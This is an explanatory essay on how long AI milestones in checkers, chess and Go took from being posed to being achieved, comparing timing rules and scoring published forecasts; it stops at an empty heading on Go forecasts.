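# How long past AI milestones took, and what that record says about general intelligence

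## How to time an AI milestone

An AI milestone is a stated goal for a machine's performance, specific enough that people can argue about whether a machine has met it. Examples include beating the world chess champion and transcribing a telephone conversation with no more errors than a professional. Researchers have set such goals since the 1940s, often guessing the year in which a machine would meet them, and machines have now met enough of them to make it worth measuring how long each one took. The usual time between stating a goal and meeting it may help us estimate how long the remaining goals will take, including general intelligence, which means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of cognitive work that people can do.

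Elapsed time is the achievement year minus the posing year, the year someone set the goal. Forecast error is the achievement year minus the predicted year, so a positive error means the milestone came later than predicted. If someone posed a goal in 1950, a forecaster expected machines to reach it in 1970, and they reached it in 1990, the elapsed time is 40 years and the forecast error is +20 years.

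To forecast the next milestone from these numbers, a forecaster needs a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is the set of past cases to which a new one is compared, and a base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that set. Suppose machines met five out of twenty comparable goals within twenty years. The base rate is 25 percent, and a forecaster who knew nothing else would give a new goal of the same kind about that chance of being met in its first twenty years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that it is often best to start a forecast from an available base rate. The difficulty is deciding which goals are comparable. A program that plays a board game can be grouped with other games, with other goals of the 1950s, or with other problems solved through faster hardware, and each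 of those classes may have a different base rate.

A more basic difficulty is that the start and end of the interval each depend on which of three rules we use.

### When the clock starts

Rule P1 counts from the year someone first published the goal. This captures the whole wait, including the years before anyone had a machine good enough to try, and it works even if nobody made a forecast. But people imagined clever machines long before they built any, so a historian who accepts every passing remark can move the start back almost at will and make the field look slow. A milder version of the same mistake is to credit an early author with a bigger ambition than he had.

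Rule P2 counts from the year someone first predicted a date for the goal. A person who names a year has at least thought about how a machine might get there, and forecasts need this starting point anyway. But P2 depends on which predictions people happened to write down and remember, and many of those are too vague to score. Muehlhauser quotes one from 1964, that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a program that beat people at chess and could do nothing else would count. He also found that long-range forecasters seldom said how confident they were, so we can't tell their firm expectations from their hunches. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) argues that a forecasting target commonly has to be well specified and possible to check unambiguously to be very useful. It suggests that loose targets may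 explain why most earlier AI forecasts did poorly.

Rule P3 starts the clock at the first formal test, prize or benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The date is usually on record, and from then on everyone can see what success would look like. But people tend to build tests once success has begun to look possible, so P3 gives a late start date, which favors the view that AI progress is fast.

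### When the clock stops

Rule A1 dates an achievement to its first credible demonstration. This is the right date for someone who wants to know whether a thing can be done at all. It is also the date the developer controls most, since the developer usually picks the opponent or the examples, and "credible" can end up meaning "widely reported".

Rule A2 requires a machine to match or beat experts in a test. Both sides agree on the conditions beforehand, so the result does not depend on a press release. But the test may be much narrower than the skill people care about, and a player's health or a programming error can decide a single match.

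Rule A3 counts a milestone as reached only when the machine's performance holds up across ordinary conditions and against the best humans. It comes closest to what most people mean when they say a machine "can do" something. Its flaw is that it has no clear endpoint, because a critic can nearly always find another condition or champion to test the machine against.

An elapsed time therefore needs both labels. A P1–A3 time and a P3–A1 time for the same skill can differ by decades, so two people who cite different times may still agree about every event.

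### Checkers, 1951 to 2007

Checkers, or draughts in Britain, shows how large the gap can get. Christopher Strachey, a schoolteacher, wrote to Alan Turing in May 1951 that he had finished a first attempt at a draughts program. History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games* dates its first run to 30 July of that year, at the National Physical Laboratory in Teddington, where it filled the machine's memory. Strachey did most of the development on a larger computer at Manchester in mid-1952, and he lectured on the program in Toronto that September. The conference proceedings published the lecture, so the P1 date is 1952.

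Strachey overstated even this modest start. He wrote that his program would play "a complete game of Draughts at a reasonable speed", but David Link, who rebuilt it and described the work in the Computer Conservation Society's *Computer Resurrection* (2012), found no code to control the endgame, detect that the game was over or announce a winner. Strachey also did not set out to beat champions, so dating the goal of championship checkers from his lecture is a generous reading of P1.

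Arthur Samuel of IBM began his own checkers program in the early 1950s and made it learn from its own games. In 1962, the A1 date, it won a game against Robert Nealey, a blind player, and the press treated the result as a machine's victory over a master. In 1965 the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that it seemed safe to predict that "within ten years, checkers will be a completely decidable game", which supplies P2.

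A formal test came later. In the late 1970s, a team at Duke University wrote the first program capable of defeating masters. *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) reports that the team accepted a $5,000 challenge match against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and then decided not to play. The paper cites a 1979 source for the episode, and that year is an adequate date for P3.

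Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta started Chinook, the program that finally met Tinsley, in 1989. Tinsley beat it in 1992 by four wins to two, with 33 draws. In the 1994 rematch he resigned after six draws, citing his health, and Chinook took the title. Science News dates the superiority of computers at checkers to 1994. That year is the obvious choice for A2, although Schaeffer and Lake concede that Tinsley's resignation was not a satisfactory way to win a championship. They give more weight to Chinook's later record of one loss in 242 games against the strongest players.

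A3 has two candidate dates, 1996 and 2007. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, judge that by 1996 Chinook was much stronger than every human player. But Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, had died in 1995, so no match could show whether the program had overtaken him. In the same paper, they prove that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and they provide a strategy that never loses. To do this, they worked backwards to compute the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, then searched from the opening until the lines of play reached that database. No human, including Tinsley, could do better than draw against the resulting strategy. This proof goes further than A3 strictly requires, but someone who refused to accept any verdict without Tinsley could defend the 2007 date.

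The table gives the elapsed time in years for each pairing.

| Goal set | A1: Nealey game, 1962 | A2: Chinook's title, 1994 | A3: Chinook ahead of all living players, 1996 | A3 at its strictest: the proof, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: Strachey's lecture, 1952 | 10 | 42 | 44 | 55 |
| P2: Bellman's forecast, 1965 | −3 | 29 | 31 | 42 |
| P3: the $5,000 challenge, 1979 | −17 | 15 | 17 | 28 |

Checkers took ten years or fifty-five, depending on the rules for timing it. The sources also disagree about some of the facts. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, for instance, place the Nealey game in 1963. Disputes like this change an entry by a year, much less than the choice of rules, which can change it by up to 45 years.

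The negative entries show why a posing date and an achievement date have to belong to the same goal. Bellman had in mind a complete solution of the game, and the Duke challenge was about the world champion, but Samuel's program beat a local player. With famous milestones, it is easy to switch from one goal to another without noticing. P3 can also mislead by starting the clock too late. The checkers federations created a Man-Machine World Championship only after Chinook had qualified for a title match in 1990, so counting from that contest gives an interval of at most four years.

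The size of the error in Bellman's forecast depends on what he meant by "completely decidable". His deadline for checkers was 1975 and the proof came in 2007, an error of +32 years. That proof "weakly" solved the game, which means it established the result from the starting position and a way to secure it. A strong solution would give the result for every position that can arise. If Bellman meant a strong solution, his error is larger than 32 years by some unknown amount, because the 2007 work did not supply one.

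Every elapsed time in the table counts calendar years, whether or not anyone was working on the problem. Researchers largely ignored checkers for more than 25 years after the Nealey game, whereas Chinook won the title within five years of being started. For the proof, Schaeffer's group spent seven years, from 1989 to 1996, computing the outcomes of all positions with up to eight pieces, then gave up because the rest was still too hard. When they restarted in 2001, the same computation took a month. A base rate built from elapsed times therefore reflects neglect and the price of hardware as well as the difficulty of the problem.

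### Pressure to declare early, and pressure to hold out

Many people believed in 1962 that a machine had mastered checkers, partly because its developer, IBM, gained from the belief. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, which reprints a chapter of Schaeffer's history of the Chinook project, recounts that IBM's president, Thomas Watson, arranged a demonstration of Samuel's program for shareholders. He predicted that it would raise IBM's stock by fifteen points, and it did. When the program beat Nealey, IBM's *Research News* described him as a former Connecticut champion and one of the nation's foremost players. Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, four years after the game, and according to Schaeffer and Lake he never ranked higher than the class below master. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

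The game was poor evidence that Samuel's program played well. Nealey gave up his last defender on the back row at move 16, a mistake that Chinook could later refute with a shallow search. Samuel's program then blundered and lost the advantage, but Nealey missed a chance to draw. He won the six-game rematch, played by mail, with one win and five draws. A few years later the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight.

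Most of this account comes from Schaeffer, who had a personal stake in it because he was building the rival program and blamed Samuel's reputation for a refused grant. In 1992 he asked an official of the Canadian funding agency why it had turned him down, and the man began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?" Still, anyone can check the surviving moves of the 1962 game, and nobody disputes the match scores. The exaggeration came from the company and the press. Samuel never claimed to have solved checkers, and he apologised in private letters for the misunderstanding.

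The premature A1 date probably also helped to delay A2, the achievement of real mastery. People thought the game was finished, so researchers moved to chess.

The opposite pressure is the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a skill as intelligence once machines have it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes while AI researchers are left with only the problems they have not solved. A popular version, known as Tesler's theorem, is "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

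The effect pushes achievement dates later in a fairly regular way. People take a task as a sign of intelligence because humans need intelligence to do it. When a program succeeds by means that look dull, people conclude that the task never required intelligence. They restate the goal to exclude those means, which reopens a milestone that a machine had passed under A1 or A2. Checkers was prone to this. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues recall that early researchers thought the easiest path to strong play was to imitate human players, and that the great lesson of game programs was how far brute search could go with very little knowledge of the game.

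Such second thoughts are sometimes fair. Some philosophers argue that the reclassification reflects a real distinction, and a person who said in 1955 that he wanted a machine to play checkers with human-like understanding could reasonably have said in 1994 that this goal had not been met. The extra condition should count only if it was part of the goal when he stated it, so if he added it after seeing the program win, the date should stand.

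The AI effect also shrinks a reference class, which is harder to notice. Someone listing AI's past goals may not think of reading printed text, because it now seems like ordinary engineering. The goals that come to mind are those still in dispute and those that made the front page.

Chess, Go, machine translation, object recognition, speech recognition and human-like conversation make it possible to study the record with less reliance on memory. Each has a history of half a century or more, which gives a long wait to measure. People published predictions of when machines would reach these goals, so there are forecasts to score. Each goal also has at least one test that outsiders would recognise, such as a title match or a conversation with a judge. But these goals are among the best known in the field, largely because machines reached them or somebody announced that they had. A list of six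 famous successes leaves out the goals that machines never reached, so a base rate drawn from it alone shows only how long a goal took given that a machine reached it, which is less than a forecaster needs to know.

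## Chess: from the 1940s to Deep Blue and beyond

Alan Turing raised the idea of computer chess at the end of 1945, before anyone had built a computer that could store its own program. In a design report for the National Physical Laboratory, he wrote that his proposed machine could easily play "a rather bad game" of chess. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, quote his guess that it would probably play "very good chess" if it could risk an occasional serious mistake. Three years later, Turing and the economist David Champernowne wrote a set of rules for choosing moves, the Turochamp, and worked through them by hand. The rules beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner.

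Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set a similarly modest goal in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), first presented in March 1949. He dismissed perfect play as impractical and merely legal play as trivial, and wanted a skilful game, "perhaps comparable to that of a good human player". If an average tournament player counts as good, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reached that standard in 1966, sixteen years after the paper. Anyone who measures from Shannon's paper to the defeat of the world champion credits him with a larger ambition than he stated.

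On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh that a computer would hold the world chess title within a decade, provided the rules let it compete. This was the first of four ten-year predictions in the lecture, which the blog Conversable Economist reproduces; the others concerned mathematics, music and psychology. The lecture was joint work with Allen Newell, Simon's partner in some of the first AI programs, and appeared the next year as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Richard Bellman, whose own forecast for checkers would later miss by 32 years, objected in the journal that published it. Simon and Newell (1958), *Letter to the Editor*, summarized his complaint as that the predictions were "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

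Edward Fredkin, a professor at MIT, set the formal test in 1980 by endowing a prize in three tiers. Tony Marsland gives the terms in a short history of computer chess, the opening chapter of a book with a preface by Thompson (1990). The first program to earn a US master's rating would win $5,000, the first to reach a rating of 2500 $10,000, and the first to attain world-champion status $100,000. Chess ratings are calculated from a player's results. A beginner has about 800, an average tournament player about 1500 and a US master 2200.

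### How the machines won

Shannon's paper described the method that eventually worked. A program lists its legal moves, then the opponent's replies to each, and so on to a chosen depth. It scores the position at the end of each line with an evaluation function, a formula that turns a position into a number. Shannon's example formula gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, added a tenth of a point for each available move, and subtracted the opponent's total, calculated the same way.

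The program then works backwards through the tree using a procedure called minimax. It assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that gives the program the lowest score, so it picks the move whose lowest score is highest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. After Black's best replies, White's three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first.

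Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same decision while examining fewer positions. Once the program has calculated that the first move guarantees +1, it starts checking replies to the second. As soon as it finds a reply worth −7, it can skip the rest, because the second move is already worse than the first.

Pruning saves so much work because the search tree grows so fast. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, estimate that each extra ply, meaning one move by one side, multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six with pruning. If a machine needs its full three minutes per move to search eight plies, searching nine would take about 114 minutes without pruning and 18 minutes with it. To search nine plies in three minutes, the machine with pruning would have to run about six times faster.

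In the 1970s programmers found that each additional ply of search added about 200 rating points, enough under the rating formula for a program to score about 76 percent against a version that searched one ply less. Faster search was therefore the obvious way to improve. Programmers also had to keep the search from stopping in the middle of an exchange. If it stopped just after the program captured a knight, it could miss the recapture on the next move, so later programs followed sequences of captures until the position was quiet.

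In 1985, Feng-hsiung Hsu, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, began designing a chip that could generate chess moves ten times faster than the 64 chips of Hitech, a chess machine at the same university. He and three fellow students used the design in Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second. Its builders said it contained relatively little knowledge of chess. Three of them moved to IBM to build a successor, later called Deep Blue, and aimed for a billion positions a second. Each extra ply, or move by one side, multiplies the work by six. Searching four plies deeper therefore takes 1,296 times as much work, so a machine a thousand times faster gains nearly four plies. At 200 rating points per ply, the gain is almost 800 points.

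### From master to world champion

Belle, built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon at Bell Laboratories, was the first machine to earn a master's rating. The better-supported date is 1983, though accounts of the Fredkin Prize sometimes give 1981. Marsland, writing in a book with a preface by Thompson, ties the $5,000 award to a rating Belle earned in 1983, and Hsu and colleagues also say Belle passed 2200 that year.

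In January 1988 a journalist asked the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he said. Ten months later Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a grandmaster and former contender for the world title, at a tournament in Long Beach, California, where it tied for first place. It won the second Fredkin award in August 1989, and by the summer of 1990 it had scored 50 percent in ten tournament-standard games against grandmasters. That score suggests the win over Larsen was not just luck, so 1988 is a well-supported date for the first credible demonstration that a computer could beat a grandmaster.

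Kasparov still beat Deep Thought easily in a two-game exhibition that October. Deep Blue defeated him in a six-game match that ended on 11 May 1997 (Hoekenga, 2007, *Mind over Machine*). The score was 3½ to 2½, and Deep Blue's team took the $100,000 that Fredkin had offered.

Observers disagreed about how strong Deep Blue was. Chabris (1997), a chess editor writing that month, called it one of the greatest players of all time and thought only politics, prejudice or IBM's reluctance could keep it out of international competition. Levy (1997), whose review of chess predictions appeared in the computer-chess association's journal, ranked it among the world's top four, alongside Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand. Crocker (1997), in a mailing-list post about Simon and Newell's forecasts, argued that nobody could yet say the first had come true. He wrote that IBM had tuned the machine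 to beat one man and that it would probably not have survived the qualifying rounds a human challenger has to play.

Crocker has a point about the word "champion", since a challenger normally has to beat many opponents with different styles, and a one-point margin over six games is weak evidence about who is better. This does not change the A2 date, because both sides agreed to the match beforehand, under tournament conditions, and the machine beat the best human player. The match did not show whether the machine's superiority would last, which is a matter for A3, and Deep Blue never played again to test it.

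AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) uses ratings instead and gives a date of 2006. That year the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka 1.2 at 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851, the highest rating any human had reached by then. The comparison is loose, because a rating measures strength relative to the other players on the same list, and the Swedish list consists of programs that mostly play each other. However, a match at the end of the year independently supports the date. Deep Fritz, a commercial program running on an ordinary computer, beat the reigning champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4–2. Programs have kept improving, and by July 2020 the top rating on the Swedish list was 3558.

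AI Impacts also calculates that machines took 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to go from beginner to superhuman play. This differs from the elapsed time used for checkers because it is counted from when a machine first played at beginner level, whether or not anyone had set a goal.

The early data are poor, as AI Impacts admits. The 1957 figure comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that rates a program at about 800 without a source. Another unsourced chart shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950, when no program could yet play a complete game. Even so, machines must have entered the human range between about 1957, when the first complete program appeared, and 1966, when the MIT program matched average tournament players. The climb from there to 2006 therefore took between 40 and 49 years, or between 31 and 40 if it ends at Kasparov's defeat. On either count, machines took at most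 nine years to get from a first complete game to the level of an average tournament player, and at least another 31 to pass the champion.

### The forecasts

Chess players and programmers made an unusual number of predictions with specific dates, and they bet money on some of them. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (one rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in the next ten years. He won the bet in 1978, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. The computer Deep Thought beat him 4–0 in December 1989, 11 years after the deadline his opponents had bet on.

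Levy was too sceptical in other forecasts. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be ...* quotes him speculating around 1973 that no program would become an International Master before the turn of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. By 1990, Deep Thought was regularly beating International Masters.

At a computing conference in 1984, a panel discussed when a computer would be the undisputed expert at chess. Monty Newborn, who organised the first computer-chess tournaments, said it would take five years. The programmers Tony Scherzer and Robert Hyatt said it would happen around the end of the century. Thompson said only that it was inevitable, and Marsland said it would never happen, or not until someone knew the limits of human skill.

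Two years later Levy plotted programs' performance ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line to world-champion level, which the line reached in 1994. In 1989, 43 computer scientists and strong players at the world computer championship in Edmonton estimated when a program would defeat the human champion. Their mean answer was 2005 and the median about 2000. Individual answers included 1994 from Hsu, 2014 from Levy and one "never". *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess players, reproduces both sets of figures from a 1991 book by Levy and Newborn.

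The table scores these forecasts and a few others, with a plus sign meaning that the milestone came later than forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made his forecast, usually given as 1998, around 1990. The 1997 column is fairer for most rows, since Hyatt, who took part in the 1989 survey, later explained that the question was about winning a match.

| Forecast | Year made | Predicted year | Error if achieved in 1997 | Error if achieved in 2006 |
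|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | 1967 | +30 | +39 |
| Newborn | 1984 | 1989 | +8 | +17 |
| Scherzer and Hyatt | 1984 | about 2000 | −3 | +6 |
| Levy's rating extrapolation | 1986 | 1994 | +3 | +12 |
| Edmonton survey, median | 1989 | about 2000 | −3 | +6 |
| Edmonton survey, mean | 1989 | 2005 | −8 | +1 |
| Hsu's answer in the survey | 1989 | 1994 | +3 | +12 |
| Levy's answer in the survey | 1989 | 2014 | −17 | −8 |
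| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | "perhaps as soon as 1992" | +5 | +14 |
| Kurzweil | about 1990 | 1998 | −1 | +8 |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010 to 2020 | −13 to −23 | −4 to −14 |

Simon and Newell's famous 30-year error is unusual among these forecasts. All the others date from 1984 or later, when forecasters had a series of ratings to work from and several had a machine of their own. Most of these later forecasts missed Kasparov's defeat by eight years or less, some too early and others too late. The Edmonton group as a whole expected it too late. Its mean would be later still, but it leaves out one person who answered "never", because a mean cannot include that answer. A median can include it by counting it as later than all the others.

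Levy's two forecasts offer the cleanest comparison between extending the rating trend and asking experts. His graph, which extended the trend, missed by three years. Three years after drawing it, with more evidence available, he gave a personal estimate that missed by 17 years. This suggests he would have done better to trust the trend, though the comparison rests on two forecasts by one person.

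The graph's forecast was not clearly more accurate than the survey's. It was three years too early, and the survey's median was three years too late. Measured from when each forecast was made, the graph's forecast was eight years and the actual wait was 11, while the median respondent expected 11 years and the wait was eight. If we use 2006 instead, which is arguably fairer to a forecast about ratings, the graph's forecast is less accurate than the survey's median or mean. But 2006 is a late date for the strongest machine, because the Swedish list ranks programs on ordinary computers and never included Deep Blue.

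It also matters which trend a forecaster extends. In 1990, Hsu and colleagues based their forecast on speed. Their next machine would be at least a thousand times faster, so by the usual rule of 200 rating points per ply it should play at about 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record rating. They thought it might beat him as early as 1992. The ratings in the same article support a better forecast. Belle reached 2200 in 1983 and Deep Thought stood at 2552 in 1990, a gain of 50 points a year. At that pace a machine would make up the remaining 350 points or so in seven years, by 1997. This calculation has the benefit of hindsight, and Levy's line through earlier ratings had already pointed to 1994. Still, yearly progress includes the delays of building a machine, which a forecast from planned speed leaves out. To judge whether Deep Blue had overtaken Kasparov, Levy compared expert guesses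 with extrapolations from positions searched per second and from yearly gains in strength. He placed it in the top four, well short of the 500-point lead that Hsu and colleagues had projected.

Detailed knowledge of the problem could make a forecast worse. Hyatt, a co-author of Cray Blitz, twice the world computer champion, expected in both 1984 and 1989 that a machine would win in about 2000. By March 1993 he had moved his forecast to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years working on the isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns to stop it. Such a pawn can win the game or be a fatal weakness, and his program could not search deeply enough to distinguish the two cases. Hyatt thought the best humans would survive the machine's tactics and exploit such gaps in its play. He was right that the gaps existed, but they did not prevent Deep Blue from winning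 in 1997.

Simon never conceded that his forecast had been a mistake. When the philosopher William Rapaport wrote to him in September 1998 to ask for its source, Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in the same position he would make them again, for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). According to encyclopedia.com's *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, he did acknowledge that he had been off by a factor of four, since the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten.

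Simon's defence is reasonable if the question is whether a machine could do it at all, which many people doubted in 1957. But his timing was wrong, and the exception for rules that might bar a machine does not excuse the error, because the best program of 1967 was nowhere near as strong as the world champion. His reasoning was also partly wrong. He and Newell expected progress from programs that imitated human problem solving, but the machines that won relied on fast search. The encyclopedia entry misstates the prediction as one about beating a grandmaster, which machines did in 1988. That makes the error look like 21 years instead of 30.

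### The dates for chess

Under P1, the posing date of 1945 is as generous as the choice of Strachey's lecture was for checkers, since Turing wrote only of very good chess. If the goal must be the championship, the posing date becomes 1957 under both P1 and P2, which cuts the longest interval from 61 years to 49. The 49 years match AI Impacts' figure only because Simon happened to give his lecture in the year of the first complete chess program. For A1, the row uses Deep Thought's win over a grandmaster, a lesser feat than beating the champion. The last three columns give elapsed times in years.

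| Milestone | P1 | P2 | P3 | A1 | A2 | A3 | P3–A1 (shortest) | P2–A2 | P1–A3 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship chess | 1945, Turing's report | 1957, Simon and Newell's lecture | 1980, Fredkin Prize | 1988, Larsen's defeat | 1997, Kasparov's defeat | 2006, top machine rating passes top human rating | 8 | 40 | 61 |

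## Go: slow progress, then AlphaGo

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. The player who controls more territory at the end wins. Amateur grades run from about 30 kyu for beginners up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan for strong players. Professionals have a separate scale, from 1 to 9 dan. To even up a game, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before play begins, and each of these handicap stones makes up for roughly one amateur grade. Handicaps let people measure the strength of Go programs long before any program could play a professional on even terms.

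The mathematician I. J. Good (1965), in *The Mystery of Go*, an article for New Scientist, thought a "reasonable game" of Go would be harder to program than one of chess. A programmer would have to put numbers on vague judgments, such as that a move was too timid or too close to the enemy, or design a program that could learn. Good gave no date, and a reasonable game is far short of a championship, so 1965 is a generous P1 date. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* mentions programs by D. Lefkovitz in 1960 and H. Remus in 1962, but gives no details except that Remus's was only partly complete. It credits the first program to Albert Zobrist, who wrote it in 1968 for a thesis on pattern recognition. It could just beat a beginner.

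In 1987, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan began sponsoring annual tournaments for Go programs. The winning program then played young humans for further prizes, with larger prizes for smaller handicaps. The top prize was 40 million Taiwanese dollars, worth over US$1 million. The British Go Association says a program could win it by beating trainee professionals without a handicap, but the programmer David Fotland says on his website, Smart Games, that the program had to beat a top professional in a best-of-seven match. He adds that the offer ran only through 2000. No program came close to winning it. The 2000 tournament winner, Wulu, lost all three of its games against local youngsters despite a nine-stone handicap, according to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*.

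### Why chess methods failed

A chess program searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches. Both steps are harder in Go. A player has about 35 legal moves per turn in chess and about 250 in Go, according to Big Think. Without pruning, a search four moves deep, counting both players' moves, covers about 1.5 million positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go.

Scoring a position is the worse problem. A chess program can roughly estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and the value of each depends on whether its group will survive and how much territory it will help enclose. Good's article illustrates this with the ladder, a chase that runs diagonally across the board. A single stone far from its start can decide whether the fleeing stones escape.

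In the Taipei Times (2006), Bob Myers, who ran a website about computer Go, estimated how much computing power a chess-style Go program would need. He assumed that scoring a position took 100 times longer than in chess and that each turn offered four times as many moves. The newspaper printed the resulting factor as 1,027, which must be 10²⁷ with the superscript lost. At Myers's rate of one doubling every 18 months, a 1,027-fold increase in speed would take 15 years, and a 10²⁷-fold increase would take about 135. The longer wait fits his conclusion that such a machine might arrive in the 22nd century.

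### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a way to do without a scoring formula. Rémi Coulom in France developed the method, now called Monte Carlo tree search, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a closely related algorithm the same year. It is hard to score a Go position in the middle of a game but easy to score a finished one, so the program plays many games through to the end and counts the wins. It repeats four steps, thousands of times if it can:

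1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree of positions examined so far.
2. On reaching a position with an untried move, add that move to the tree.
3. From there, play more or less random moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. Record the win or loss at every position along the path.

When time runs out, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

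The first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that have had few trials. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's version, known as UCT, the program picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the total number of tries from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. A move with 33 wins in 60 tries scores 0.55 + 0.28 = 0.83, and a move with 5 wins in 10 tries scores 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18. The program tries the second move next, because ten games are too few to dismiss it. As results accumulate, the search concentrates on a handful of good moves.

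The method also made faster computers useful again. Extra processing power had done little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, but a UCT search is easy to spread over many processors.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, an AI company that Google acquired in 2014, added two neural networks to this search. A neural network is a program with many numbers that training adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples.

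AlphaGo's policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability. Two teams worked on such networks in 2014. One of them, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey, trained theirs on professional games, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. DeepMind trained its network to predict strong players' moves, then improved it by playing it against versions of itself. AlphaGo's value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. It learned from positions in games that AlphaGo's networks had played against each other.

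The policy network's probabilities steer the first step of the search toward plausible moves. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo combines the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played from there to the end. Good had thought that a numerical judgment of a position would be very hard to write down, and had named learning as the alternative. The value network learned to make that judgment.

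In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, a 9-dan professional and one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1. In January 2017 it played top professionals online at fast time limits and won all 60 games. It then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, 3–0 in a match held on 23–27 May 2017, according to computer-go.info.

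Three games can't show that AlphaGo was better than Ke Jie overall, as Grace (2020) concedes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, a page for the research project AI Impacts. But in October 2017 DeepMind announced a version that had beaten the May version in 89 of 100 games, odds of about 8 to 1. If odds multiply from one opponent to the next, as rating systems assume, the new version would have been the favourite against Ke Jie as long as the old one could beat him in more than 11 percent of games. Grace therefore considers 2017 a reasonable date for machines reaching the top human level.

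### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Handicap games allow programs from different years to be compared on one scale. The computer-go.info graphs count each amateur grade as one stone and each professional grade as a third of a stone, set professional 9 dan equal to amateur 9 dan, and treat a handicap of n stones as worth n − ½. An 8-dan professional is therefore rated 8⅔, so when the program MoGo beat one with a nine-stone handicap, its implied strength was 8⅔ − 8½, or about 0.2. The table applies this rule to several wins.

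| Date | Result | Implied strength in amateur dan (0 means 1 kyu) |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1997 | HandTalk wins two of three games against trainees of about 6 dan, 11 stones | −4.5 |
| 2008 | MoGo beats an 8-dan professional, 9 stones | 0.2 |
| July 2010 | MoGoTW beats a 5-dan professional, 7 stones | 1.2 |
| March 2012 | Zen beats the 9-dan professional Masaki Takemiya, 4 stones | 5.5 |
| March 2015 | DolBaram beats the 9-dan professional Cho Chikun, 4 stones | 5.5 |
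| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui, no handicap | at least 6.7 |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, no handicap | at least 9 |

Between late 1997 and March 2012, programs gained ten stones, or 0.7 stones a year. At that rate, they would have reached 9 dan in 2017, a year after the Lee match. But from 2012 to 2015 the best programs still needed a handicap of about four stones against top professionals, so AlphaGo made up at least three and a half stones within a year of DolBaram's win. This jump broke the trend of the previous three years and brought programs close to the eighteen-year trend.

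These figures are rough because several rest on a single game, the British Go Association doubts how seriously professionals took such exhibitions, and the hardware varied. One event in 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo played Fan Hui on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips (computer-go.info's match list gives 48).

DeepMind's money and hardware helped, but Zen's results suggest that the method mattered more. Zen, a rival program without hardware on AlphaGo's scale, nearly caught up with the professionals within the year. Eight days after the Lee match ended, it beat a 9-dan professional with a three-stone handicap. Later in 2016, running on a single server with four graphics cards, it won one of three even games against Cho Chikun.

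Progress through the human range was still slow. Grace estimates that programs passed beginner level before 1987, so they took at least 30 years to go from there to superhuman play. Her evidence for the early years is a chart in her 2013 report, based on informed guesses from Fotland and a Go wiki.

### The forecasts

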